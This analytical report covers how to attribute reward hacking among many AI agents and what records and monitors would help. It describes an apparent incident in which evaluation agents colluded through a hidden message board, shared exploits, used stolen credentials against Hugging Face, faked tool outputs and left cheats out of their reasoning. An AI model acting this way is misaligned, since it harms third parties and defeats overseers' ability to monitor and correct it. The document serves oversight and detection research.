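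Designers could reply that the agents' own decisions came between the design and the hack. Chockler and Halpern discuss a legal textbook example in which one person drops a lit cigarette near a forest and another deliberately pours oil on the dying fire. According to the textbook, only the second person caused the forest to burn. The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI's agents, which had clear instructions to use only the intended flaw, and many of which recognised that the attack went beyond their task. But Chockler and Halpern count the first person as a cause too, if the second would not have started a fire without seeing the first one. The analogy also understates developers' responsibility, because they trained the agents, while the first person had no such influence over the second.

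A stronger reply is that some of the people involved may deserve little blame, given what they knew and believed. ExploitGym's creators did not mean to include impossible tasks, and it can be difficult to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI had turned off its filters to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI should have known more in July than in May. Anderson says that researchers had already warned that groups of agents might collude or develop dangerous abilities together, though in May few people would have expected a message board in a package server. When OpenAI restarted the evaluations in July, it knew that agents had broken into that server, so its failure to realize that they were communicating is a weaker excuse for the second board than for the first.

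Designers may also object that the but-for test counts too many people as causes. These might include the people who left their Hugging Face credentials exposed and whoever wrote the package server's software. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal. People install packages from shared servers every day, but running tens of thousands of persistent agents without the usual safeguards is unusual, so the refinement points to the evaluation's operator more than to the software's developers.

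For compensation, the exact shares of blame may matter little. Under the American rule of joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers, who must then seek contributions from the others. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle and Billy has no money, Suzy may have to pay all of it. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that such rules reflect more than blame. The rules still suit a case where the agents own nothing and one company ran them all.

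Even if the developer is held responsible, it still has to examine what each agent did. OpenAI can isolate its servers and remove impossible tasks without knowing which agent posted which exploit. But to train against the behaviour, it has to decide which of about 1,200 trajectories to penalise, and for which actions. Penalising the wrong agent could teach the model to stop reporting cheats that other agents had posted.

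## How accurately the responsible agent can be labelled

A developer can penalise the right trajectory only after someone has identified it. Most of the evidence on how well people and models do this comes from ordinary failures rather than hacks. In this task, which researchers call failure attribution, a judge reads the record of a team of agents' failed run and names the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong.

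### The first benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. The agents had to answer real-world questions, for example by searching the web. In 126 runs, an algorithm had assembled a team for the question, and these runs lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of up to five agents, and lasted up to 130 steps.

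Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t in trajectory τ is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

where τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory after someone replaces that action with a correct one and adjusts the later actions to fit. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. This is the but-for test with a rule for breaking ties.

The three experts who labelled the runs followed guidelines that differ from this definition. They had to choose one agent, even if none had made an obvious mistake, and if several had made mistakes, they were to choose the one whose mistake was most serious. Suppose one agent makes a minor mistake at step 3 and another makes a serious one at step 7, and correcting either would have made the run succeed. Experts following the guidelines would choose the second agent, although the first is responsible under the definition.

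Each expert labelled about a third of the runs and marked 15 to 30 percent of the labels as uncertain. The group discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, then checked one another's remaining work. The whole process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Because the experts reached agreement through discussion, the final labels do not show how often they would have agreed independently.

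*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently review 289 runs and mark every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how to do the task. One expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Agreement on which agent was responsible was probably higher, because two experts can mark different steps by the same agent.

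### What automatic methods achieve

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o as a judge. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5 percent accuracy, but it found the exact step only about 9 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, with 14.2 percent accuracy, but it named the right agent only about 32 percent of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the step.

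The best accuracies published in 2026 are much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model first map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of popular films, a second agent missed one of them while comparing two rankings, and a later step repeated the wrong total. DeFA correctly identified the second agent as responsible, since the table contained the right information.

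The table below includes two newer benchmarks. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know where the error is. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, which uses failures that arose naturally.

| Benchmark and method | Right agent (%) | Exact step (%) |
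|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best GPT-4o methods in 2025 | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Who&When, GLM-5.2 reading the whole log | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| Who&When, GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Who&When Pro, sample of text runs, GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 85.4 | 80.3 |
| TraceElephant, best systems in Su and colleagues' comparison | 70.8 | 38.4 |

The TraceElephant figures come from *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One version of a small model achieved the figure for the agent, and a differently trained version of the same model achieved the figure for the step. Neither this comparison nor Deng and colleagues' tests included the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which might do better.

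DeFA's advantage on Who&When shrinks when near misses count as correct. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log without DeFA, it often missed the labelled step by only one. Accepting answers within one step raises its score from 17.9 to 46.7 percent, and DeFA's from 52.7 to 57.1 percent. Within three steps, the scores are 68.5 and 71.7 percent. A three-step margin is generous in a ten-step run, but it might be enough for a person debugging a long one. It would be less useful for assigning penalties, because the next step often belongs to another agent.

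In and colleagues blame the early poor results mainly on benchmarks that accept only one answer. They ranked steps by how many experts had marked them and compared this ranking with one based on a model's repeated answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built teams and 0.79 on generated ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. Their criticism of single-answer benchmarks is sound, but it cannot fully explain the early results, because DeFA greatly improved exact accuracy on the same single-answer labels.

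### High scores for the wrong reason

A judge can score well on some of these benchmarks without understanding the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs in Who&When Pro by an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's makers had inserted the errors in a way that left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so a rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, which did not use this clue, was right in 58.8 percent of cases.

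Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7 percent. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, these models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9. Deng and colleagues did not train their judges on the labels, so their results probably depend little on this clue. But a developer who trained a judge on inserted errors and then used it on real runs could be badly misled.

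In another benchmark, AFTraj, a simple classifier that saw only the words of one step at a time tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3 percent. The classifier did better on inserted errors (65.7 percent to 48.1) but much worse on natural failures (20 percent to 54.5). They tied only because the benchmark contains about twice as many inserted errors as natural ones. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting how far a method beats a guess based only on where errors usually fall.

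### Failures without a culprit

Sometimes no single agent is at fault. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies failures by kind rather than by responsible agent. It lists 14 kinds, drawn from more than 1,600 runs, which Deng and colleagues describe as covering problems of design, coordination and verification. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) concludes from this list that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. If a team fails because its designer gave no agent the job of checking the answer, requiring the label to name an agent means blaming one for the designer's omission.

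The catalogue labels whole runs, so its labels don't identify which agent or step was responsible. Sorting errors by type is also difficult for models. On Who&When Pro, which has its own list of error types, DeFA usually found the right step but chose the right type at most 41 percent of the time.

Other failures come from outside the team. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of the 100 failed runs it prepared for labelling because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Guidelines like those for Who&When would have required an annotator to blame an agent for each of the 12.

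### Why a hack is harder to label

In failure attribution, the judge is given a run that is known to have failed. A hacked run has passed, so somebody has to notice the hack before the responsible agent can be labelled. GPT-4o was usually more accurate when it was given the correct answer to the question, but this would not help with an agent that had copied the correct answer from somewhere it should not have looked, because its answer would match.

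The test for a decisive error also stops working when an agent cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. If we replace the cheat with honest work, the run still passes, so no step appears decisive. Checking whether the change removes the hack, rather than whether it changes the score, would fix the test, but the judge would then need a reliable way to recognise hacks.

The step that mattered may also be in another run. An agent on OpenAI's message board could use a method that a different agent had posted hours earlier while working on another task. If a judge has to choose a step from the log of the agent that used the method, it can name only that agent. If training had already taught agents to look for such notes, part of the cause would not appear in any current log.

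Even with complete logs, the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error gives odd results when several agents supply the same cheat. Suppose agent A posts an exploit and agent C uses it. Removing either A's post or C's action would prevent the hack, so the rule selects A, who acted first. If agent B independently posts the same exploit and C would use either post, removing just one post would not prevent the hack, so the rule selects C. B's post moves the label from A to C even though A and C behaved exactly as before, a problem hidden by benchmarks with one correct answer per run.

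### How good the labels in hacking studies are

Studies of hacking have produced very accurate labels for the narrower question of whether a particular submission is a hack. In Vaid's first experiment, his automatic detector had a precision of 0.78, meaning that the language models that checked the submissions it flagged judged 78 percent of them to be hacks. After he revised the detector, its precision was between 0.994 and 1.00 in the next six experiments.

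Precision also doesn't measure how many cheats a detector misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are cheats, and a detector flags 80 of them and nothing else. Its precision is 1.00, although it missed 20 cheats. Vaid's readers checked a random tenth of the unflagged submissions. In this example, the same check would find about two of the missed cheats, enough to show that the detector misses some but too few to estimate the number well.

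The manual audit by Hu and colleagues found no false alarms among 400 confirmed hacks. If those 400 were a random sample, the true rate of false alarms is probably below about 0.75 percent. This, too, is evidence of precision and does not show how many hacks their rule missed.

In both studies, the researchers knew who wrote each submission and usually knew where the first cheat came from, so they did not have to work out who was responsible. An investigator of a real incident has neither piece of information.

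Labels for what an agent knew are less certain, because they usually depend on its written reasoning. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read the reasoning that accompanied each confirmed hack by their trained models and label it as acknowledging the trick, leaving it out, or presenting it as legitimate or even as a protection against cheating. They checked these labels against those given by people and other models. The two Qwen models left out or disguised the trick in about 30 percent of cases, and the Llama and Gemma models did so in nearly all of theirs. Leaving it out was much more common than disguising it.

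A judge that looked for an admission in the reasoning would therefore catch most of the Qwen models' hacks and almost none of Llama's or Gemma's, though all four models had cheated. This difference does not show that Llama and Gemma knew less about what they were doing. The absence of an admission is weak evidence of innocence, and a developer who treated it as an excuse would penalise models more heavily for being open about their hacks.

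### Using AI agents to investigate other agents

In the OpenAI investigation, Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents often managed large groups of other agents and produced well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to check. The investigators estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing.

Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had faked tool outputs found 96, but missed at least one known case, the agent that had started the main message board. Estimates also varied with the criteria used. One search found that at least 20 percent of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches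 with looser criteria put the figure at around 50 percent.

One case shows how an analysis agent could adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. Those agents were cheating too, so a judge that counts their approval in an agent's favour would tend to blame agents less when they cheat as a group.

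People made attribution errors too. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name. It usually referred to the main organiser, which had taken the name from the agent that started the board.

The investigators could establish which agent wrote a message more easily than why it did. To check whether their transcripts covered the right agents, they took 100 random messages and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

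Wijk and colleagues think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but nobody could have read so much in six days. Better instructions helped somewhat. Using several different models might help more, since In and colleagues found that the combined judgments of models from different companies matched the experts' rankings better than repeated judgments from one model. But models from different companies can share a bias, so people still need to do some of the checking.

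### What a label should allow

Cases like these need more than one name per run. A more useful label would answer separate questions and allow a different degree of certainty for each. For example, A and B might both post an exploit, and the log might show that C read only A's post before using it.

| Question | Possible label |
|---|---|
| Who used the exploit? | C, certain |
| Who supplied it to C? | A, certain |
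| Who else made it available? | B, certain, but C did not read the post |
| Would C have cheated without A's post? | Undetermined |
| Did C know that it was cheating? | Probably, if C's reasoning discusses how to fool the test |
| Did A know? | Undetermined, if A's reasoning does not mention the purpose |

Such a label can name several agents, or none if the cause lies in the design. If scoring gives partial credit, a judge could do well by accusing everyone. Xu and Gao found this on Aegis, a benchmark where several agents can be at fault. With partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent. When only the exact set of guilty agents counted, blaming everyone scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent. Benchmarks should therefore report the stricter measure too.

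A label should also separate an agent's degree of responsibility from the judge's confidence. If two of three experts blame a step, that measures their agreement, and the step did not necessarily contribute two-thirds of the harm. All three might agree that an agent contributed very little. A judge that cannot settle on one step can give a range of steps. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions a method that returns a region of the log with a calibrated probability of containing the error.

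A judge that can answer "undetermined" names the wrong agent less often. Suppose a judge that must always name an agent is right in 72 of 100 runs, which is about DeFA's accuracy on Who&When. If a developer penalised every agent it named, 28 penalties would go to the wrong agent. If the judge instead named an agent in only the 60 clearest cases and got 55 right, there would be 5 wrong penalties and 40 runs for people to examine. But an agent that hid its part well enough to get an "undetermined" answer would then escape the penalty, and training could favour hacks that are hard to trace.

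A developer can limit this risk by not making every correction depend on identifying the responsible agent. To withhold the reward from a hacked submission, the developer only needs to know that it is a hack, and researchers can already label hacks with few false alarms. Identifying the agent that supplied the cheat is harder, but the developer needs to do so only to penalise that agent.

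## What the record of a multi-agent run must contain

Tracing where an agent got a cheat depends on what the system happened to record. Wijk and colleagues had unusually good material from OpenAI: about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They still had to reconstruct several basic facts that ordinary software could have logged at the time.

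### What was missing from OpenAI's records

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that recovering these would take too much time and computing. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by checking the date and time on its computer, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 20 entries later, 10:10, they would place the fifth of those entries at about 10:02:30.

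The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. However, known times tend to cluster, so most of these tests were easy, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Such errors can change which agent seems to have thought of something first. At least three agents seem to have faked a tool's output before the agent whose method spread did, but the investigators acknowledge that they may have put these events in the wrong order because of their timestamps.

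Container resets also erased agents' recent activity from their transcripts. The investigators estimate that this removed 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the board. One agent later found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. An unknown share of the transcripts also stopped early.

The copy of the board covered only one place on the package server. Agents also left messages in other folders, in descriptive fields attached to stored files, and in requests for web pages that did not exist. Some passed files to one another outside OpenAI. The first board of the July evaluation was in one of these other places, and agents were using it about five hours before the main board began. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the agents' unapproved communication on the server. The investigators found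 this figure plausible but did not check it carefully.

The agents chose their own names on the board, so at first the investigators could not be sure that a name always referred to the same agent. They became more confident once they had enough transcripts to trace almost any message to its author. Some transcripts also contained the false tool outputs mentioned earlier.

### Estimating how much was missing

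To find out how complete their transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent search for the action that had written each of the 100 random messages mentioned earlier. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found only the agent, for example because the message dated from after the transcript broke off or from a period that a reset had erased. It found no author for the last one. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.)

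This test can reveal missing transcripts because it starts from the messages. If a message has no author in the transcripts, a transcript or part of one is missing. A search that starts from the transcripts can find only what is in them. The test had already exposed a serious gap in the first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the break-in. Of 15 messages about Hugging Face in an earlier sample, the investigators could trace only three to an author in that set, and a closer search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It later supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen only because they mentioned the board's address.

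The investigators concluded that the agents in the final set wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. That is a fair best estimate, but one of the 100 sampled messages was unexplained, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 94.6 percent. The investigators estimated that the transcripts captured a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90 percent. Both figures apply only to the main board between July 7 and 13, because the sample could not include messages sent through channels that nobody copied.

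### Fields and the questions they answer

The gaps in OpenAI's records suggest what a system should write down while the agents are running.

| Field | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity and model version** | An ID that the system assigns and the agent cannot change, the exact weights and instructions, and a new segment number after each reset | Which copy acted, and which model would a developer have to retrain? |
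| **Ordered actions** | A sequence number and a time for every action | What came first? |
| **Reads and writes** | Every shared item an agent opened, as well as every item it created | Who had seen the cheat before using it? |
| **Provenance of messages and files** | The author, the version, and any earlier item it copies or edits | Where did the content come from? |
| **Changes to shared state** | What each change replaced or deleted | What could a later agent have found? |
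| **Rewards** | Each agent's score from each evaluator, and the reward used in training | Did the cheat pay, and what did training reinforce? |
| **Permissions** | The tools, logins and network addresses an agent was allowed to use, and those it did use | Did the agent break a rule? |
| **Links between runs** | Earlier runs that left material behind or helped to train the model | Did the cheat begin in this run? |

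Permissions need their own field because the same action can be allowed in one run and forbidden in another. OpenAI had not given internet access to the agent with the impossible spreadsheet task. It had allowed the agent with the missing protein file to search public websites for it, and that agent broke the rules only when it used a stranger's login. A log of web addresses alone would not show which access was allowed.

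Links between runs matter even when the runs belong to different organisations. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. OpenAI had found Hugging Face logins among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after its own investigation. Hugging Face had found in its records the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Neither company could have made the connection as quickly from its own logs alone.

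Reads are the field developers are most likely to omit, because a read changes nothing. The investigators had to recover them from the transcripts. A model picked out up to ten important reads and five important writes in each stretch of text, and software matched the two. A read counted only if the agent visibly acted on the message. This is enough to trace a cheat from one agent to the next, but it leaves out agents that saw a cheat and ignored it. Measuring how often agents copy a cheat after seeing it, which is one of the quantities in the propagation factor, requires counting those agents too.

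### Which events could have influenced which

Clock times do not settle what influenced what. Two machines' clocks may disagree, and a note posted at 10:02 has no effect on an agent that never reads it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport addressed this problem in 1978 in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, where he defined a relation called "happened before". Applied to agents that share files, event x happened before event y if any of these is true:

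- The same agent did both, and did x first.
- Event x wrote something that event y read.
- A chain of such steps leads from x to y.

If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through any recorded channel.

The earlier case of agents A, B and C, in which two posts contain the same exploit and C reads only one of them, provides a short sample log. All three agents run the same model version.

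| Event | Agent | Time | Action | Leaky score | Strict score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | 10:00 | Writes note N1, which contains the exploit | – | – | – |
| b1 | B | 10:02 | Writes note N2, which contains the same exploit | – | – | – |
| c1 | C | 10:04 | Submits an honest attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c2 | C | 10:06 | Reads N1 | – | – | – |
| c3 | C | 10:09 | Submits code that uses the exploit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

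A's post (a1) happened before C's second submission (c3), because C read the post (c2) before making that submission. B's post also has an earlier clock time than c3, but the two are concurrent because nobody read N2, the note B posted.

A vector clock, a later refinement of Lamport's idea, gives each event one number per agent. Each number is the count of that agent's events that could have influenced this one, with the event itself included in its own agent's count. For c3 the numbers are (1, 0, 3), which means one event by A, none by B and three by C.

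If the system had not recorded reads, c2 would be missing and the numbers for c3 would be (0, 0, 2). The log would still show that A and B posted the exploit and that C used it. But we could no longer conclude that C got it from A, because a1 would be concurrent with c3, just as b1 is. C might have learned the exploit from A, from B or from neither, and knowing that A posted it two minutes before B would not help us decide.

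The full log supports the conclusion only if it covers every channel. If C could also have seen N2 in an unmonitored folder, the zero for B means only that no one recorded a read. The log should also keep the version of N1 that C received, since A could edit the note afterwards.

Training software can also hide the order of events by treating all agents as if they acted at the same moment, as in a Markov game. Suppose agent A delivers a parcel, which earns the team 1 point, and agent B breaks one in the same step, which loses the team 1 point. The team receives 0, just as if both had stood still, and nobody can tell from the reward whose action earned or lost anything.

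Terry and colleagues criticise this format in *PettingZoo* (2021), which introduces a widely used software library for multi-agent learning. They point out that the code behind many such games processes the agents' actions one after another, and they trace bugs in published environments to this mismatch. For example, if two agents move into the same square "at once", a rule in the code has to determine which one gets it. They instead propose the agent environment cycle, in which agents act in turn, the environment takes its own turn, and each turn can produce rewards. The log would then show +1 after A's action and −1 after B's.

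Turns make the record clearer, but they do not show how much each agent contributed. For example, if a door opens only when two agents push it, the reward arrives after the second push, and a careless reader would give the second agent all the credit.

### Tracing standards

Companies that run agents already collect traces of the agents' actions, mainly to find faults and control costs. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, was developed to follow one request through many separate services. A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, and records when it started and ended and which operation launched it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which were still in development in 2025, add standard names for the agent, the model, the tool and the amount of text processed, but make recording the text itself optional.

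This works well when a planner calls a coder, because the coder's span records the planner's span as its parent, but it works less well for a message board. A's write and C's read belong to separate traces, neither operation launched the other, and C's trace may show only that C called a tool. OpenTelemetry allows links between traces, which developers use to connect the sender and receiver of a queued message. But the shared service then has to record which trace wrote each item, and developers will not set this up for a channel they do not know exists. It is safer for every shared service to log all reads and writes by default, whatever its purpose.

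PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, starts from the items instead of the operations. It describes the items, the activities that used or generated them, and the people or programs responsible. For example, it can record that C's second attempt used N1, which A's run had generated. But PROV has no standard fields for a model's weights or an agent's permissions, and neither standard was designed for reinforcement learning. A developer could combine the two but would still have to add the rewards, the evaluators and the history of the model's training.

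### What detectors can do with the record

The easiest detector to run compares two scores for the same work. When the prompt in Hu and colleagues' training described the tricks, the models' pass rate on the leaky evaluator rose while their strict pass rate stayed near zero. A developer who had recorded only the leaky score would have seen steady progress. Recording both scores for each agent also helps a developer decide which agent to investigate. If one agent passes 80 percent of leaky tests and 10 percent of strict ones, and another passes 50 and 48 percent, the developer should investigate the first. The confirmed-hack rule can then identify individual hacked submissions. This comparison misses any cheat that works on both evaluators, so *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* recommends a final check that does not share the first evaluator's weaknesses.

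A second detector looks for the same trick in runs that should have had no contact. A match is stronger evidence of contact when agents rarely think of the trick by themselves. Suppose a tenth of the agents have read a note describing it, and half of those use it. If one in 1,000 of the other agents invent it, about 98 percent of the agents that use the trick have read the note. If the tasks are impossible and 30 percent of the others invent it, that share falls to 16 percent. In Hu and colleagues' measurements, two Gemini models that had seen only honest examples produced no confirmed hacks, so in that setting a hack was good evidence of copying. It would be much weaker evidence among thousands of persistent agents with impossible tasks.

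Arbitrary details are better evidence than the idea itself. Messages on the OpenAI agents' main board began with "zz", which put them at the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. The prefix made the messages and the agents that handled them easy to find. OpenAI selected its larger set of transcripts by searching for the board's address followed by "zz", which would miss agents whose transcripts did not contain that string.

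Other detectors look at actions in sequence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that installing a package, looking up a login and sending a request to an outside server each seem ordinary, and that only the sequence reveals a break-in. In a multi-agent run, one agent can find a login, another can test it and a third can use it, so a monitor that reads one transcript at a time may never see the whole sequence. The monitor also needs a record of the reads and writes that connect the agents' steps.

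Finally, a monitor can read the agents' reasoning, but how well this works varies greatly, even for one model. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B acknowledged the trick in its reasoning for at least 98 percent of its confirmed hacks when the prompt asked for hacks or allowed them, but for at most 2 percent when the prompt only described the tricks or prohibited them. Gemma 3 12B acknowledged the trick for at least 88 percent of its hacks under every prompt, but the version that had learned the tricks from documents almost never mentioned them.

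OpenAI's agents were much more open and discussed at length how to deceive the scorer. A search by Wijk and colleagues found none that considered disguising its own reasoning. The investigators are not sure why, but the agents may have learned that nobody scores their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that were penalised for revealing a hack hid it instead, so a developer who uses this detector to set rewards may gradually make it useless.

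### Reviewers that reject honest work

A reviewer can stop a hack before other agents see it, but it may also stop genuine solutions. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review on teams in which the Qwen source wrote the plans. In the first, the programmer had to audit its own code after every attempt, checking whether it would work for any valid input or merely got past the tests, and rewrite it if it merely got past the tests. The request for the audit did not name any trick. Only the version after the audit went to the evaluator. This reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

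In the second kind, a separate verifier read the code and accepted or rejected it. The researchers told it only that a teammate wanted to merge a solution and that it should decide whether the solution was correct and legitimate. They also built the verifier into the team's working loop, where it reviewed the code after the planner and programmer had made up to four attempts to pass the leaky tests. After each of up to four rejections, the team received the verifier's comments and could try again.

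With 13 models in each role, every verifier reduced the number of hacks delivered, and several cut it to zero or nearly zero with every programmer. The researchers read every submission that passed the strict evaluator and kept only the genuine ones, so that they could count how many genuine solutions even these verifiers rejected. They counted each wrong rejection as an error even if the team later succeeded. The error rate therefore overstates how often a verifier left the team without an answer, though each rejection still added a round of work.

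Verifiers that could see the leaky evaluator's verdict also tended to accept hacks from commercial models more often than hacks from open ones. They were not told who had written the code, so the commercial models' hacks probably looked more convincing. Testing a verifier on crude hacks may therefore overstate how well it would catch hacks by capable agents.

False rejections can also help a cheat to spread. If a verifier checks all work before the next agent sees it, and its decisions do not depend on anything else, the propagation factor becomes

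R(with review) = R × a(hack) / a(other)

where a(hack) is the chance that the verifier accepts a confirmed hack, and a(other) is the chance that it accepts any other passing submission. Take the factor of 3.40 that Hu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A verifier that accepts 20 percent of hacks and 90 percent of other work reduces it to 0.76, so a rare cheat dies out. If the verifier accepts 20 percent of hacks but only 50 percent of other work, the factor is 1.36 and the cheat still spreads, because the verifier has removed much of the honest work that would have diluted it. The record should therefore include rejected submissions and the reasons for rejecting them, or nobody can calculate the second rate. Agents should not be able to read those entries, since Vaid found that they also copy rejected cheats.

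### Would an alarm have stopped the attack?

Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of reasoning and actions, and now applies it to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An agent first got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data early on July 11, so the alert would have come by early on July 10, around or before the time the agents found working logins. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know what its agents had done until a week afterwards.

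The estimate is plausible because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for, and did not say how many false alarms the system produces. If 30,000 agents take part in an evaluation and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have to check 30 false alarms along with the real one. A model that left its plans out of its reasoning, as some of Hu and colleagues' models did, might not trigger an alarm.

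An alarm also has to lead to action, and an earlier one did not. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning of its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package server as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI's staff had seen the most important warning sign two weeks before the breach, even if its incident leaders did not understand it. Another team had noticed message-board activity earlier still, around the end of May.

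OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of an alert, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Given what happened in June, this rule may prevent more harm than a more sensitive monitor would.

### Storage, privacy and tampering

The text of a large run needs little storage. A transcript of five million tokens, at about four bytes each, takes up 20 megabytes, so 30,000 of them take up 600 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Copies of shared files and containers need more space, but a system can store each distinct file once and refer to it by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Timestamps and read events add very little data, and OpenAI found it impractical to recover the missing times later. Reading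 the record takes more resources than storing it, but separate fields for reads, writes and rewards reduce the work because ordinary software can search them without a language model.

Privacy is a stronger objection to recording everything. A complete log copies whatever the agents saw, which in the Hugging Face attack included stolen logins and private code. Anyone who can read the log can use those logins, and if agents can read it, it becomes another channel between them. A system can instead store a keyed hash of each login, which is a fingerprint that nobody can test guesses against without a secret key. The hash still shows whether two runs used the same login. Hashing doesn't work for messages, because an investigator has to read a message to understand how it might have influenced an agent. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the full text, let few people read it and delete it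 after a fixed period, while keeping IDs, times and fingerprints for longer.

Commercial secrecy also limits access. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but the company allowed them to publish only 30, so outside readers have less evidence to check the researchers' conclusions against.

A record is also only as trustworthy as the system that holds it. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the graders and monitors use a different source. By July 19, agents also had administrator rights over the system that ran the package server, and OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed old messages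 before the copy was made, but they cannot rule it out.

The usual protection against tampering is an append-only log outside the agents' reach. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the match with the next. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to a separate machine. These measures don't detect entries that were false when they arrived, such as a false command output from an agent that controls the program reporting it. Detecting those requires a second record from another source. If a transcript shows a download that the package server never logged, one of the two records is wrong.
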